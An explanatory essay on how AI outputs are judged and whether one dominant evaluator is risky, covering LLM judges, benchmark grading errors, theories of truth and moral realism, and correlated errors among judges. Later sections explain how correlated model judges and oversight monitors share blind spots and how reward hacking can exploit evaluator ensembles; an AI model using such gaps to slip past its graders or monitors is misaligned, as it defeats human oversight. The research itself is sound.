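# Pluralism and centralised evaluation of AI outputs: the risk of a single standard of truth

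## How AI answers are judged, and by whom

AI evaluation means judging whether an AI system's outputs are correct, useful or safe. Most of these systems are language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text to answer whatever a person types. A language model can give many different answers to the same question, and the text it learned from does not reliably show which are good, so the judgment has to come from elsewhere. An "evaluator" is whoever or whatever makes that judgment, whether a person, another model, a program or an institution, and its "standard" is the rule it uses to decide.

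Evaluation is centralised when most developers must satisfy the same evaluator, or when most evaluators reproduce one evaluator's judgements. It is pluralistic when it allows more than one defensible verdict or standard. Which is better depends a good deal on the kind of question and on how the evaluators work.

### The evaluators

Human raters supplied the feedback used to train the first widely used chatbots. The method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has three steps (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then ask people which of two answers to the same prompt is better, and use the choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how a person would rate an answer. Finally, the original model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring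 answers more likely. The raters never see most of the answers their choices shape. The reward model extrapolates from the sample they did see, so its scores reflect their haste and tastes as well as their knowledge.

An LLM judge is a language model instructed to grade the outputs of language models. It receives the question, the answer and often a rubric, a list of criteria such as "warns about the interaction with alcohol". It returns a verdict on each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts into a score. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that rubrics extend training to open-ended tasks whose answers are not simply right or wrong, but that the result then depends heavily on the quality of the grader.

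Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions, many of them with an answer key. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. Many of the answers were formulas, which physicists can write in many equivalent ways. The team thought that using an LLM judge to translate them into a common notation would add a source of error, so they supplied values for the symbols so that agents could give numerical answers. The best agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of the 50 problems.

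Some AI answers can be checked by a program, called a verifier. Some verifiers compare a number with an answer key, and others run code against tests. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof, no matter who wrote it, only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. Developers use verifiers to score benchmarks and to supply rewards in training, mostly in mathematics and programming.

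Outside organisations also test models. Artificial Analysis, for example, runs benchmarks and publishes an index of the results, and other firms look for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards. Their independence is open to question. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations that companies produce themselves or commission from vendors they choose.

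Governments also evaluate AI models. In the United States, a centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests models for risks to national security, often before the public can use them. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which also announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST has since added a platform that grades models' performance in selected areas, according to Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, put the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

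### What one verdict can do

A scoring program can reject an answer that is mathematically identical to the one in the answer key. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), for which physicists were recruited to re-examine six benchmarks, reports an example from PHYBench, a benchmark whose problems reach the level of the Physics Olympiad. Three identical balls, each of weight P, touch one another on a smooth surface with a rope around them. A fourth ball of the same weight rests on top, and the task is to find the tension in the rope. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6), and the key gives (√6/18)P. These are equal, as multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 shows, but the program gave the model zero because it measures how far one written expression is from another.

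If a developer had used the same program to supply rewards, training would have tended to make the model's answer less likely. It would have favoured whichever algebraic form the answer key's author preferred, without improving the physics.

The mark also counts towards a ranking. On 100 PHYBench problems, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 26.5%, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 39.5% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 46.5%. The physicists then removed 13 defective questions, and an LLM judge graded answers to the rest. All three models scored between 87% and 91% this time, and GPT-5.6-Sol moved from last place to first, with a lead of only 0.3 points.

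Developers use such tables to choose between versions of a model, and a bad enough result on a safety test can delay a release. Buyers read them too. Ansari and colleagues note that low marks in physics suggest weaknesses that would extend to quantitative work in finance and technology. A bank might therefore reject a model because of a fault in somebody else's scoring program.

The verdict may instead go straight to a user. A student whose tutoring software ran this check would see a right answer marked wrong, and a student who needs a tutor is unlikely to know enough to object.

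### Why models grade models

The use of LLMs as judges is recent and has spread very quickly. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analysed the evaluation methods in 3,334 conference papers on open-ended text generation. Fewer than 1% of the papers from before 2023 used an LLM judge, compared with 46% of those from 2025. The share using human evaluation fell from 51% at the start of the decade to 43% in 2025. Only 16% of the 2025 papers explicitly checked the judge against human ratings.

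Those figures describe published research, and companies may work differently. The Chinese developer DeepSeek describes its own practice in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). For tasks that are easy to check, its training relies on simple programs and test cases. For the rest, DeepSeek dropped the usual reward model, and the network that writes the answers also grades them against rubrics, guided by only a small set of human annotations.

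Model judges are also used in oversight, which means checking what AI systems do and correcting them, during training or use. For example, a reward can discourage bad answers, and a monitor can read a working AI agent's actions and alert a person who can stop it. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call one model checking another "a default instrument of AI oversight". The uses they list include grading benchmarks, filtering training text, supplying rewards and watching deployed systems.

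Cost and speed explain much of this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three inexpensive LLM judges, each of which assessed about 5,000 pairs of an output and a criterion. The cheapest judge cost roughly $2 and the most expensive $20, and two of the three finished in about 15 minutes. A person who spent one minute on each pair would need more than 80 hours.

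AI judges had to be reliable as well as cheap. Lambert, in *Lecture 7* of a course on these methods, says that models reached this point with the GPT-4 class, and that earlier ones were too unreliable to produce or supervise training data. AI feedback still has different faults from human feedback. The publisher Manning, summarising a textbook chapter on AI-made training data, gives the rule of thumb that human data is noisy but has little bias, and AI preference data is the reverse. Random errors cancel out over many ratings, but a judge that favours longer answers, for example, will do so every time, and collecting more of its verdicts does not correct the bias. Adding different judges may help less than expected, because they are often wrong about the same cases.

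Model judges are also used because people struggle to check the outputs, a problem that grows as models improve. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of their 50 problems. Ansari and colleagues had a team of Yale faculty and graduate researchers, but still lacked the people and expertise to audit more than 56 of the 70 problems in CritPt, the benchmark of research-level physics. Model judges are therefore most attractive on the questions where it is hardest to check how well they judge.

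### Four questions

What an evaluator ought to be looking for depends on what "correct" means, and the meaning shifts from one question to another.

A mathematical proof is valid if each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, and it is hard to see what a second standard of validity would add. Two checkers who disagree about whether a proof is valid cannot both be right, and a program can settle the disagreement if someone writes the proof in a formal language. People still need to judge whether the formal statement captures what the mathematician had in mind. They also need to judge which proofs give insight, since a theorem may have several valid proofs and only one that does.

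Historians still argue over the origins of the First World War, and doctors may argue over whether a drug or an underlying illness killed a patient. Something definite happened in each case, but the records are incomplete and nobody can run events again. A correct answer could be the one that matches what happened, the one that the surviving evidence best supports, or the one that most experts accept. These can differ, because a minority of experts is sometimes right. Experts who name different causes may also each be right about part of the story, as when one historian points to the decisions of July 1914 and another to the system of alliances. The best available answer might weigh several causes and admit uncertainty, but a grader using an answer key that lists only one cause would mark it wrong.

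Two people can agree on a patient's diagnosis, prognosis and likely reaction to a distressing truth, yet disagree about whether a doctor may withhold it, because one gives more weight to the patient's right to know and the other to sparing the patient distress. A "correct" answer to this question could be one that is lawful and follows the professional code of a particular country. It could be one that is morally right, if moral questions have answers that do not depend on anyone's opinion, which philosophers dispute. Or, more modestly, it could be one based on reasons that informed people on the other side would accept as reasonable, though not persuasive. Whoever writes a rubric for this question has to choose among these meanings, perhaps without noticing.

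The last example is the instruction "Write a metaphor about time." An answer can fail by not being a metaphor or not being about time, but no answer key could list every answer that succeeds. According to *Lecture 8* of the same course, "Preferences are what we reach for when there is no right answer." The lecture's example is choosing between two poems. A correct answer would then be one that somebody prefers, so the verdict depends on who is asked.

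Models give strikingly similar answers to this prompt. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reported two clusters of answers, rivers and weavers. A typical response reads "Time is a river, ceaselessly flowing, carrying us along its currents." *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and found one dominant image with a long tail of others. The river appeared in 80.5% of 750 responses and a sculptor, the next most common image, in 18.4%; some responses offered several comparisons. Neither team collected human answers to the same prompt, so the figures do not establish that models are less varied than people. They also do not show how far evaluation is responsible for the similarity. With this kind of question, each answer may be acceptable on its own, and the problem, if there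 is one, is that so many are alike. A judge who sees one answer at a time cannot notice that.

### Sound answers marked wrong

An evaluator can fail by accepting a bad answer or by rejecting a good one. Accepted bad answers tend to be discovered later because they cause trouble, but a rejected good answer is harder to detect because it looks the same as an error in the table of results.

Physics offers a rare chance to count such cases. Ansari and colleagues audited the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed on every attempt in three benchmarks built from public exercises and examinations. The grader, the answer key or the wording of the question was at fault in 148 of 152 cases, and the model in only four. These were the most suspicious cases, so the proportion is a poor guide to how often verdicts are wrong in general. In a similar case, Chandra and colleagues first marked several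 of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, but when they went back to the experts who had contributed the problems, they found subtle mistakes in the experts' solutions. The experts corrected these, and the model's answers proved to be right.

Strict evaluation need not work this way. A program that compares written forms is crude, and a better grader can recognise the same tension in two notations. The scoring rules of *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, also accept a different valid derivation, and when an answer conflicts with the reference solution, the scorers check both against the question. But this check requires someone who can work out the answer again independently. That is possible for the tension in a rope but much harder for the causes of a war, and for the doctor's dilemma there may be no neutral calculation to redo.

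An evaluator strong enough to remove most errors from models' answers may also remove sound but unfamiliar answers, because they rest on a method, an interpretation or a moral starting point that its standard does not allow for. An answer that one evaluator rejects may survive in models judged by another, but a dominant evaluator's rejection affects most models at once. Little evidence then remains that anything is missing, because those models have stopped producing the answer.

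## One truth, one standard and one judge

A person can object to a single strict evaluator and still believe that every question has one true answer. The argument that one truth requires one evaluator combines three separate claims: that each question has exactly one true answer, that one standard should decide which answers count as correct, and that one body should apply that standard. Someone who accepts the first claim may still want several standards, and someone who accepts a single standard may still want many judges to apply it.

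### Where the claims come apart

Suppose a patient dies after taking a new drug. A drug regulator watching for early signs of danger will want to record the case on a reasonable suspicion, because a danger it misses could kill other patients. A criminal court trying the doctor who prescribed the drug should demand much stronger proof. The regulator may list the death as a possible drug reaction while the court acquits, and neither has made a mistake. Whether the drug contributed to the death has only one true answer, but the regulator and the court need different standards of proof because their errors cause different harms. An AI grader that applied the court's standard to answers written for the regulator would reject useful warnings.

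A single standard does not require a single judge either. Everyone who checks a mathematical proof in Lean applies the same rules, but anybody can run the program, and programmers have written independent checkers in case the original has a bug. When the standard is vaguer, such as "shows a good understanding of the causes", two examiners can read it differently, so an examination board may want a chief examiner to settle disputes. This practical reason for having a final judge is stronger when the standard is vaguer.

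There can also be a single standard and a single judge where there is no single truth. A poetry competition may use one rubric for all entries and let one poet decide the winner, even though nobody thinks there is one true metaphor about time.

Historians who disagree about the origins of the First World War usually still believe in a single past. One may be asking why war broke out in the summer of 1914 and not in an earlier crisis, and another why a quarrel in the Balkans drew in so many countries. These questions can have different true answers, but the difference is easy to miss because both answers are called "causes". Historians can therefore name different causes even if every precise question about the war has exactly one true answer.

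A person can oppose a single judge without accepting relativism, the view that what is true varies with a person, a culture or some other framework. The most common worry about a dominant evaluator is that it will be wrong, which assumes that the truth does not depend on its verdict. An extreme relativist would have trouble stating this worry, because if an answer is true for a community whenever the community's accepted evaluator approves it, that evaluator cannot make a mistake.

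### Truth, warrant, consensus and approval

A claim is true if things are as it describes them. It is warranted if the available evidence and reasoning support it well enough. There is consensus on it if most of the relevant experts accept it, and it has an evaluator's approval if the evaluator gives it a good mark. People often use "correct" for all four.

The history of continental drift shows the difference between one truth, one standard and one judge. In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and later moved apart. His evidence included the fit between the coasts of Africa and South America and the similar fossils and rocks on both sides of the Atlantic. Most geologists, especially in the United States, rejected the idea, partly because the forces he suggested were far too weak to move a continent. In the 1960s, evidence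 from the ocean floor persuaded most of them that the continents do move, as parts of larger plates.

The continents were moving in 1912, whatever people believed. The case for saying so grew stronger over the next half century, and the consensus reversed. How strong the case was by 1930 is debatable, because critics were right that the proposed forces were too weak to move continents. An AI grader using a 1930 American textbook as its answer key would have marked a true answer wrong, and a model trained on those marks would have learned to stop giving it. A grader that checked whether the answer reported the evidence fairly, including the lack of an adequate mechanism, could have approved a good answer on either side.

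Some philosophers tie truth more closely to inquiry, which might seem to give a well-run evaluator more authority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019), Charles Sanders Peirce described truth in 1878 as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". He meant the agreement that inquiry would reach if it could go on indefinitely, rather than any actual agreement, so his account gives no reason to treat the geologists' consensus of 1930 as the truth. John Dewey went further and held that claims are neither true nor false until inquiry has tested them. He came to speak of "warranted assertibility" in place of truth. On that view, Wegener's hypothesis became true only when geologists had verified it, which is odd because the continents had been moving all along.

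William James linked truth to usefulness, and the standard objection is that some truths are useless and some falsehoods useful. The objection has some force against training on ratings, since a person may prefer a reassuring answer to an accurate one. Even a conscientious rater can only compare an answer with their own beliefs. Queloz (2025) points out in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* that human annotators tend to penalise answers that conflict with what they take to be the truth.

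A few philosophers hold that truth itself is plural. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pluralist Theories of Truth* (2012) defines pluralism as the thesis that there is more than one way of being true. For example, the claim that a ladder is in the garage may be true because it corresponds to the facts, while a legal claim may be true because it coheres with statutes and precedents. Moderate pluralists accept that all true sentences also share some general property of truth, and strong pluralists deny it. Neither position is relativism, because a sentence that is true in any of these ways can be true absolutely, for everyone.

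Critics reply that the differences between ladders and laws are enough to explain why we investigate them differently, without supposing that there are two kinds of truth. There are many ways to score a goal in football, but that hardly shows that there are several properties of being a goal. Critics also argue that strong pluralism undermines itself, since all true sentences would share the property of being true in at least one way. Pluralists can answer that this shared property is less basic than the ones it is built from. The dispute matters little for evaluation. Whichever side is right, a grader has to check different things in a legal answer and an answer about a ladder, and pluralism about truth does not imply that a single legal question has two right answers.

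### Two designs for weighing evidence

An evaluator can check some claims directly and has to take others on trust. Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, calls these situations verification and testimony, and argues that AI systems need different norms for them. The validity of a mathematical proof doesn't depend on who wrote it. But when an institution reports on its own practices, or a witness describes something nobody else saw, who is speaking is part of the evidence. In Loi's example, a conservative policy institute's support for a carbon tax may carry more weight than an environmental group's would, because the institute risks annoying its own side.

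Loi then contrasts two designs for an "epistemic constitution", a public set of norms for how an AI system weighs evidence and forms conclusions. The "Platonic" design assumes that someone can certify correct reasoning. Under this design, the system judges an argument by its logic and evidence and by default ignores who makes it, while a central authority approves models, sources and viewpoints. The "Liberal" design sets procedures instead of conclusions, so two systems that follow the same norms may reach different verdicts. A norm passes if people who want to keep inquiry cooperative and self-correcting could not reasonably reject it. Loi thinks the norms that would pass include giving reasons that others can examine, representing disagreement fairly, and changing one's mind in response to arguments but not to mere pressure. A system may also consider the source of an argument if it can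 explain why the source matters.

Loi's evidence that current models lack clear norms starts with an audit of two of them. In one conversation, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rated an argument for keeping Germany's constitutional limit on public borrowing 0.65 out of 1, but 0.60 when the same text was attributed to a leading Social Democrat. Its stated reason was that the position did not fit the party's usual stance. In another conversation, its rating of an argument for relaxing the limit rose from 0.65 to 0.75 when the argument was attributed to a former finance minister known for fiscal conservatism. Its explanation counted the mismatch in the argument's favour, because economic constraints must be severe to have outweighed the minister's ideology. It also ended one conversation by recommending that people judge arguments regardless of who makes them, and another by stressing the importance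 of considering the source. The ratings within a conversation usually came one after another, so earlier answers may have influenced later ones, but the audit still suggests that using a single model as the judge does not guarantee a consistent standard.

Loi followed the audit with a larger, preregistered study. It used six fixed texts, with two taking opposite sides on each of three subjects: American AI policy, the German borrowing limit and Swiss nuclear energy. Loi attached pairs of sources to each text and asked for each rating in a separate request so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. Five chat models and a specialised evaluator called Jev gave 2,976 usable ratings, though not every system rated every subject.

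The sharpest contrast Loi reports came from OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. It gave a national-security argument an average score of 0.359 when the text was attributed to CODEPINK, an American anti-war organisation, and 0.639 when it was attributed to the College Republicans, a student group. A civil-rights argument received 0.742 under CODEPINK and 0.721 under the College Republicans. The gap between the names was therefore 0.28 on one text and almost nothing on the other. Neither a general preference for the College Republicans nor a difference in quality between the texts can explain this, even together, because the gap should then be about the same on both texts.

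The most likely explanation is that the model gave the argument a lower score because an anti-war group seemed unlikely to have made it, but the study does not prove this. Loi did not separately vary how familiar, credible or expert the sources were. The study also did not include ratings of the texts without a source, so it cannot show whether CODEPINK's name lowered the score or the College Republicans' name raised it. The effect also varied across systems. For GPT-4o and Jev, the difference between the gaps stayed below 0.05 on every pair tested, but Loi warns that this does not prove they ignore sources.

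An earlier experiment did include the missing baseline. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) had four models evaluate 4,800 statements on 24 topics. Loi reports that the models agreed less with policy statements attributed to "a person from China" than with the same statements unattributed. Agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to zero. The model's stated reason was that a Chinese person could be expected to share the Chinese government's position, which is a reason to doubt the attribution but has no bearing on whether the statement is right.

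Loi's remedy is to assess three things separately: how good the argument is, how credible the source is on the subject, and whether the source made the argument. GPT-6 Sol could then have rated the national-security argument as strong and its attribution to CODEPINK as doubtful. This seems sensible, and an evaluator could still use information about sources.

The choice between the two designs is less clear. A rule to ignore the source is easy to audit, because anyone can swap the names and see whether the score changes. If a Liberal evaluator gives uneven scores, its designers can always attribute them to context, and Loi accepts that a gap between sources that varies with the argument is not in itself a violation. A more careful Platonic designer could also write rules for when a source deserves extra trust. Loi replies that how much people and institutions stand to lose by disagreeing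 with their own side varies too much for anyone to list the rules in advance. That is plausible for political testimony, but less so for narrow fields with long records of who has been reliable.

The Platonic design, as Loi describes it, combines all three claims about truth, standards and judges, but a critic could reject its central authority and still keep its rule about sources. The Liberal design allows different verdicts, but it is still one set of norms, and it would not stop a single company from applying them to every model.

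### Values that conflict

Queloz's main argument concerns a hope about AI expressed by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who spoke of a "relatively simple web of truth" in which true things connect and lies do not fit. In geography, for example, a model that has learned that Paris is west of Prague can work out that Prague is east of Paris. It can also detect a false claim that contradicts other facts it has learned. A grader could use the same connections to check an answer that is not in its answer key.

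Truths about values may not form such a web. Queloz draws on value pluralism, the view that there are many distinct values, that they sometimes conflict irreducibly, and that no common unit or general ranking settles every conflict. When the doctor is deciding whether to withhold a distressing truth, it may be true both that the doctor ought to speak, because the patient has a right to know, and that the doctor ought to keep silent, because speaking would cause suffering. Queloz argues that both beliefs may survive the conflict, whereas if two beliefs about geography conflict, at least one must be false. If the doctor speaks, the reason for silence still leaves regret, and perhaps a duty to stay and comfort the patient.

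Value pluralism does not make the choice arbitrary, because the doctor can have good reasons to think that one value matters more in this case. Value pluralists can also hold that values are real. Pluralism does threaten a moral standard that achieves consistency by ignoring one side of a real conflict. A rubric that always ranked honesty above comfort would penalise an answer for correctly describing the comfort lost by being honest. Queloz makes a similar criticism of a project that extracted moral requirements from a language model and then filtered them for consistency. A single rubric could avoid the problem by requiring answers to set out both considerations, so the argument counts more against a fixed ranking of values than against a single standard.

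A model that lists many values may still rely on a single judge. Queloz discusses Kaleido, a model that lists the values that bear on a situation and scores how relevant each one is. For lying to protect a friend's feelings, it might list honesty and the friend's well-being. But its training data came from GPT-4, and its scores largely predict which values GPT-4 would have mentioned.

Value pluralism has serious opponents. Utilitarians measure every value by its contribution to a single one, such as the satisfaction of preferences, so a calculation could in principle resolve any conflict. Many Kantians hold that nobody can have a duty that is impossible to fulfil, so at most one of the doctor's two duties is real. Regret is not decisive evidence for pluralism either, since a utilitarian can regard it as a useful habit that makes people careful about causing harm. Queloz does not claim to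 refute these views, and the conclusion about AI holds only to the extent that the pluralists are right.

Another part of the argument depends less on pluralism. Even if an adviser weighed every consideration perfectly, the doctor would still have to decide whether to act on the advice, and Queloz holds that nobody else can make that judgement. The doctor has more to judge when values conflict. However, this part of the argument is about a person deciding how to act, and a hospital may still need one rule for all its doctors. It can defend the rule as fair or workable without claiming that it captures the whole moral truth.

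### Whether anyone can certify a moral truth

Moral realists hold that moral claims try to report facts and that some of them are true. Some definitions add that the facts must be independent of human minds, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism*, this condition is hard to define because the moral status of an act usually depends on mental states such as intentions and pain. For a realist, the question of whether the doctor may withhold the diagnosis can have a true answer that neither a medical association nor an AI company can change by voting. Realism therefore supports the claim about truth, at least where values do not conflict in the way Queloz describes, but it leaves open which standard would find the answer and who should apply it.

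Constructivists hold that moral truths depend on what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011). On this view, moral truths are not independent of us, but they are not mere opinion either. This does not by itself favour a single official procedure, because an actual panel of experts, or a company's team of rubric writers, has limited time and information, and its members have interests of their own. Their agreement is at best evidence of what rational agents would agree to under the specified conditions.

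Relativists hold that a moral claim is true or false only relative to a framework, such as the values of a society. On their view, a worldwide evaluator that applied one country's rule about medical honesty everywhere would give wrong answers in some places, though a single standard could be right within one country. Relativism also does not guarantee tolerance. If a society's values require it to impose its own standard on everyone else, a relativist has no neutral standard by which to object. People who want many judges therefore need an argument other than relativism.

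Realism offers a firmer basis for criticising a dominant evaluator, because it allows that the evaluator, and everyone who agrees with it, could be mistaken. It offers much less support for the evaluator's own judgements because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) notes, realists disagree about which moral claims are true. Some explain moral disagreement by the distorting effects of emotions and interests. That explanation applies to evaluators too, including a company that would lose customers by giving an unwelcome answer. Other realists suggest that people who seem to disagree are sometimes talking past each other, and may both be right when properly understood. In that case, a grader that treated their answers as contradictory would wrongly reject one of them.

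Sceptics also argue that evolution shaped our moral beliefs to help us survive and cooperate, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if those beliefs matched independent moral facts. Realists reply that cooperation may itself be morally valuable, in which case the match is no great coincidence. They add that evolution also shaped the abilities people use to do abstract physics, and few conclude from this that physics is unreliable. These replies may well show that some moral beliefs are justified, but they do not show which people hold them.

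It is harder to identify the best moral judges by their record than the best weather forecasters. Everyone can see whether it rained, but to check a moral judge's record, somebody would first have to decide which past verdicts were right. On disputed questions, that decision would rest on the same moral views that are in dispute. An evaluator can confidently reject a defence of slavery without any special access to moral facts, because people of almost every serious moral outlook condemn it. But informed people acting in good faith still disagree about whether a doctor may withhold a distressing truth. An evaluator that marks one side wrong needs a reason to trust its own judgement over theirs, and the existence of a moral fact is not such a reason.

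## When several evaluators amount to one

If nobody can show which evaluator should make the final decision, using several seems safer, but how much safer depends on how independent they are. One evaluator can dominate through its power or because the others' judgments correlate with its own.

An evaluator dominates by power when most developers must satisfy it, whether or not they think its verdicts are right. A government office that could block any model from sale would dominate this way, and so would a private benchmark that most large buyers insisted on. Other evaluators may disagree, but their opinions have little effect.

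Evaluators whose errors are correlated can amount to a single standard even if none of them has authority over the others. Suppose nine companies each pick their own LLM judge, and the nine judges tend to be wrong about the same answers, perhaps because they were trained on much the same text. A good answer that one judge rejects will probably fail with the others too, so a developer gains little from being free to choose among them.

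Either kind of dominance can occur without the other. A regulator with complete power could consult experts who think very differently, and a market with no regulator could fill up with near copies of one judge. Laws and contracts record power, so it is fairly easy to see. Correlation is harder to see because good judges also agree when they are right. To find out whether judges share mistakes, somebody has to compare their verdicts with independently established answers.

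### Condorcet's jury

The classic argument for many judges is a theorem published in 1785 by the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that it applies to a majority vote between two options. It assumes that voters are competent, meaning that each is more likely to be right than wrong, and independent, meaning that one voter's mistake does not make another's more likely. Under these assumptions, a larger jury is more reliable, and a very large one is almost certain to be right.

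If nine independent judges are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time. This is the sum, from k = 5 to k = 9, of the chance that exactly k judges are right, which is (9 choose k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(9−k). If the nine judges are identical, they vote the same way on every question, so the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as one judge.

In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List argue that the independence Condorcet's jury theorem assumes requires jurors' votes to have no common cause more recent than the facts of the case. But jurors in a courtroom all see the same evidence, which is such a cause. If a lying witness is persuasive, most of the jurors will believe the lie, and adding a thousand more will not help. LLM judges that learned from similar text have much the same problem.

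This problem has no easy fix. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, a working paper with the same title as the encyclopedia entry, argue that the assumptions of independence and competence are in tension. For example, among trials with the lying witness, the jurors' remaining mistakes may well be independent, since the shared cause is the same in every trial. But in those trials each juror is more likely to be wrong than right, so the assumption of competence fails, and a larger jury does worse than a single juror.

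### How many judges a panel is worth

Many evaluations average scores instead of counting votes, and a simple formula gives the effect of shared error on the average. Suppose n judges each give an answer a score equal to its true quality plus an error. The errors all have variance σ², which measures how widely they spread. Any two judges' errors have correlation r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the average error is then σ² × (r + (1 − r)/n). Adding judges shrinks only the (1 − r)/n term, so the variance never falls below rσ².

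With m fully independent judges, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of evaluators, the number of independent judges that would do as well as the real panel:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Nine judges with an error correlation of 0.25 count as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.25) = 3 independent judges. A hundred count as 3.9. No panel with this correlation counts as more than four, because the formula for n judges with correlation r, n/(1 + (n − 1)r), approaches 1/r as n grows.

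*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows that the formula is exact for averaged scores if the judges' errors have equal variances, and that r can be the average over all pairs when some pairs are more alike than others. If some judges are much noisier than others, the calculation needs every variance and covariance. The formula also ignores any constant error, such as every judge marking every answer one point too high, which averaging doesn't remove.

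Averaging can even make a biased panel look better than it is. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives an example of twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 and whose random errors are independent. Averaging their scores reduces bias only as much as averaging about 1.1 independent evaluators would, but it cuts random error to 29% of one evaluator's. The panel's scores are therefore repeatable but almost as biased as those of any one member.

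For majority votes on right-or-wrong questions, the formula is only an approximation, and sometimes a poor one. It treats nine judges who are each wrong 30% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.25, as equivalent to three independent judges, whose majority would be right 78% of the time. If the nine all copy one colleague on a quarter of the questions and judge independently on the rest, their majority is right about 85% of the time. Suppose instead that half the questions are easy, with each judge wrong 7% of the time, and half are hard, with each wrong 53% of the time. The correlation is still about 0.25, but the majority is right only about 71% of the time because it is usually wrong on the hard questions. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) makes the general point that correlations between pairs cannot determine how often a whole group fails together.

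Afrin and Shihab also prove that a panel's shared errors cannot be detected from its own scores. Suppose five judges all give high marks to answers with bullet points. Those answers may be better, or the judges may share a bias towards bullet points, and the scores would look the same either way. Disagreement between judges shows only the errors they do not share. A developer who treats agreement as a sign of accuracy will therefore miss the shared errors, which averaging cannot remove.

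### Different models, same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured shared error in more than 350 models. For each pair of models, they took the multiple-choice questions both got wrong and counted how often both had picked the same wrong answer. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard whose questions have three wrong options each, the average pair matched about 60% of the time, compared with a third if the models had chosen among the wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

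Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the team controlled for company and architecture. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions both missed, although the team knew of no public link between the two models. Picking the best model from each of several companies may therefore be a poor way to get independent judges.

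Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges, with each judge's own answers as the answer key. The judges overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones. Suppose a judge gets 20 of 100 questions wrong. A weaker model gets 40 wrong, including 15 of the judge's 20, and on nine of those 15 it gives the same wrong answer as the judge. It gets credit for the 55 questions that both got right and for the nine shared mistakes, so it scores 64 instead of 60. A stronger model gets only ten wrong, including eight of the judge's 20, and five of those eight match the judge's answer. It gets credit for the 78 questions that both got right and for the five shared mistakes, but not for the 12 that it got right and the judge got wrong. It therefore scores 83 instead of 90, and the measured gap between the two models is 19 points instead of 30.

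Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar bias in a setting closer to ordinary LLM judging. Nine judges marked other models' free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. To measure how similar a judge and a model were, the team first calculated their expected agreement, which is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate, for example, will agree at least 81% of the time because both are right. The team's similarity score, CAPA, is the agreement above the expected level, divided by the maximum possible agreement above that level.

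The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between mark and similarity. Some of this correlation is legitimate, since a good judge will resemble a good model. But after the team controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, and statistically significant for all nine. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67% correct. On a multiple-choice version of the test with an answer key, Llama scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. Excluding a model from judging itself does not remove this bias if the replacement judge makes similar mistakes.

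Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that errors became more alike as accuracy rose. They compared only models of similar accuracy from different developers, so that near copies from one company would not distort the result. The study shows only an association. Testing for a cause would require making models less similar without changing their abilities, which the team could not do.

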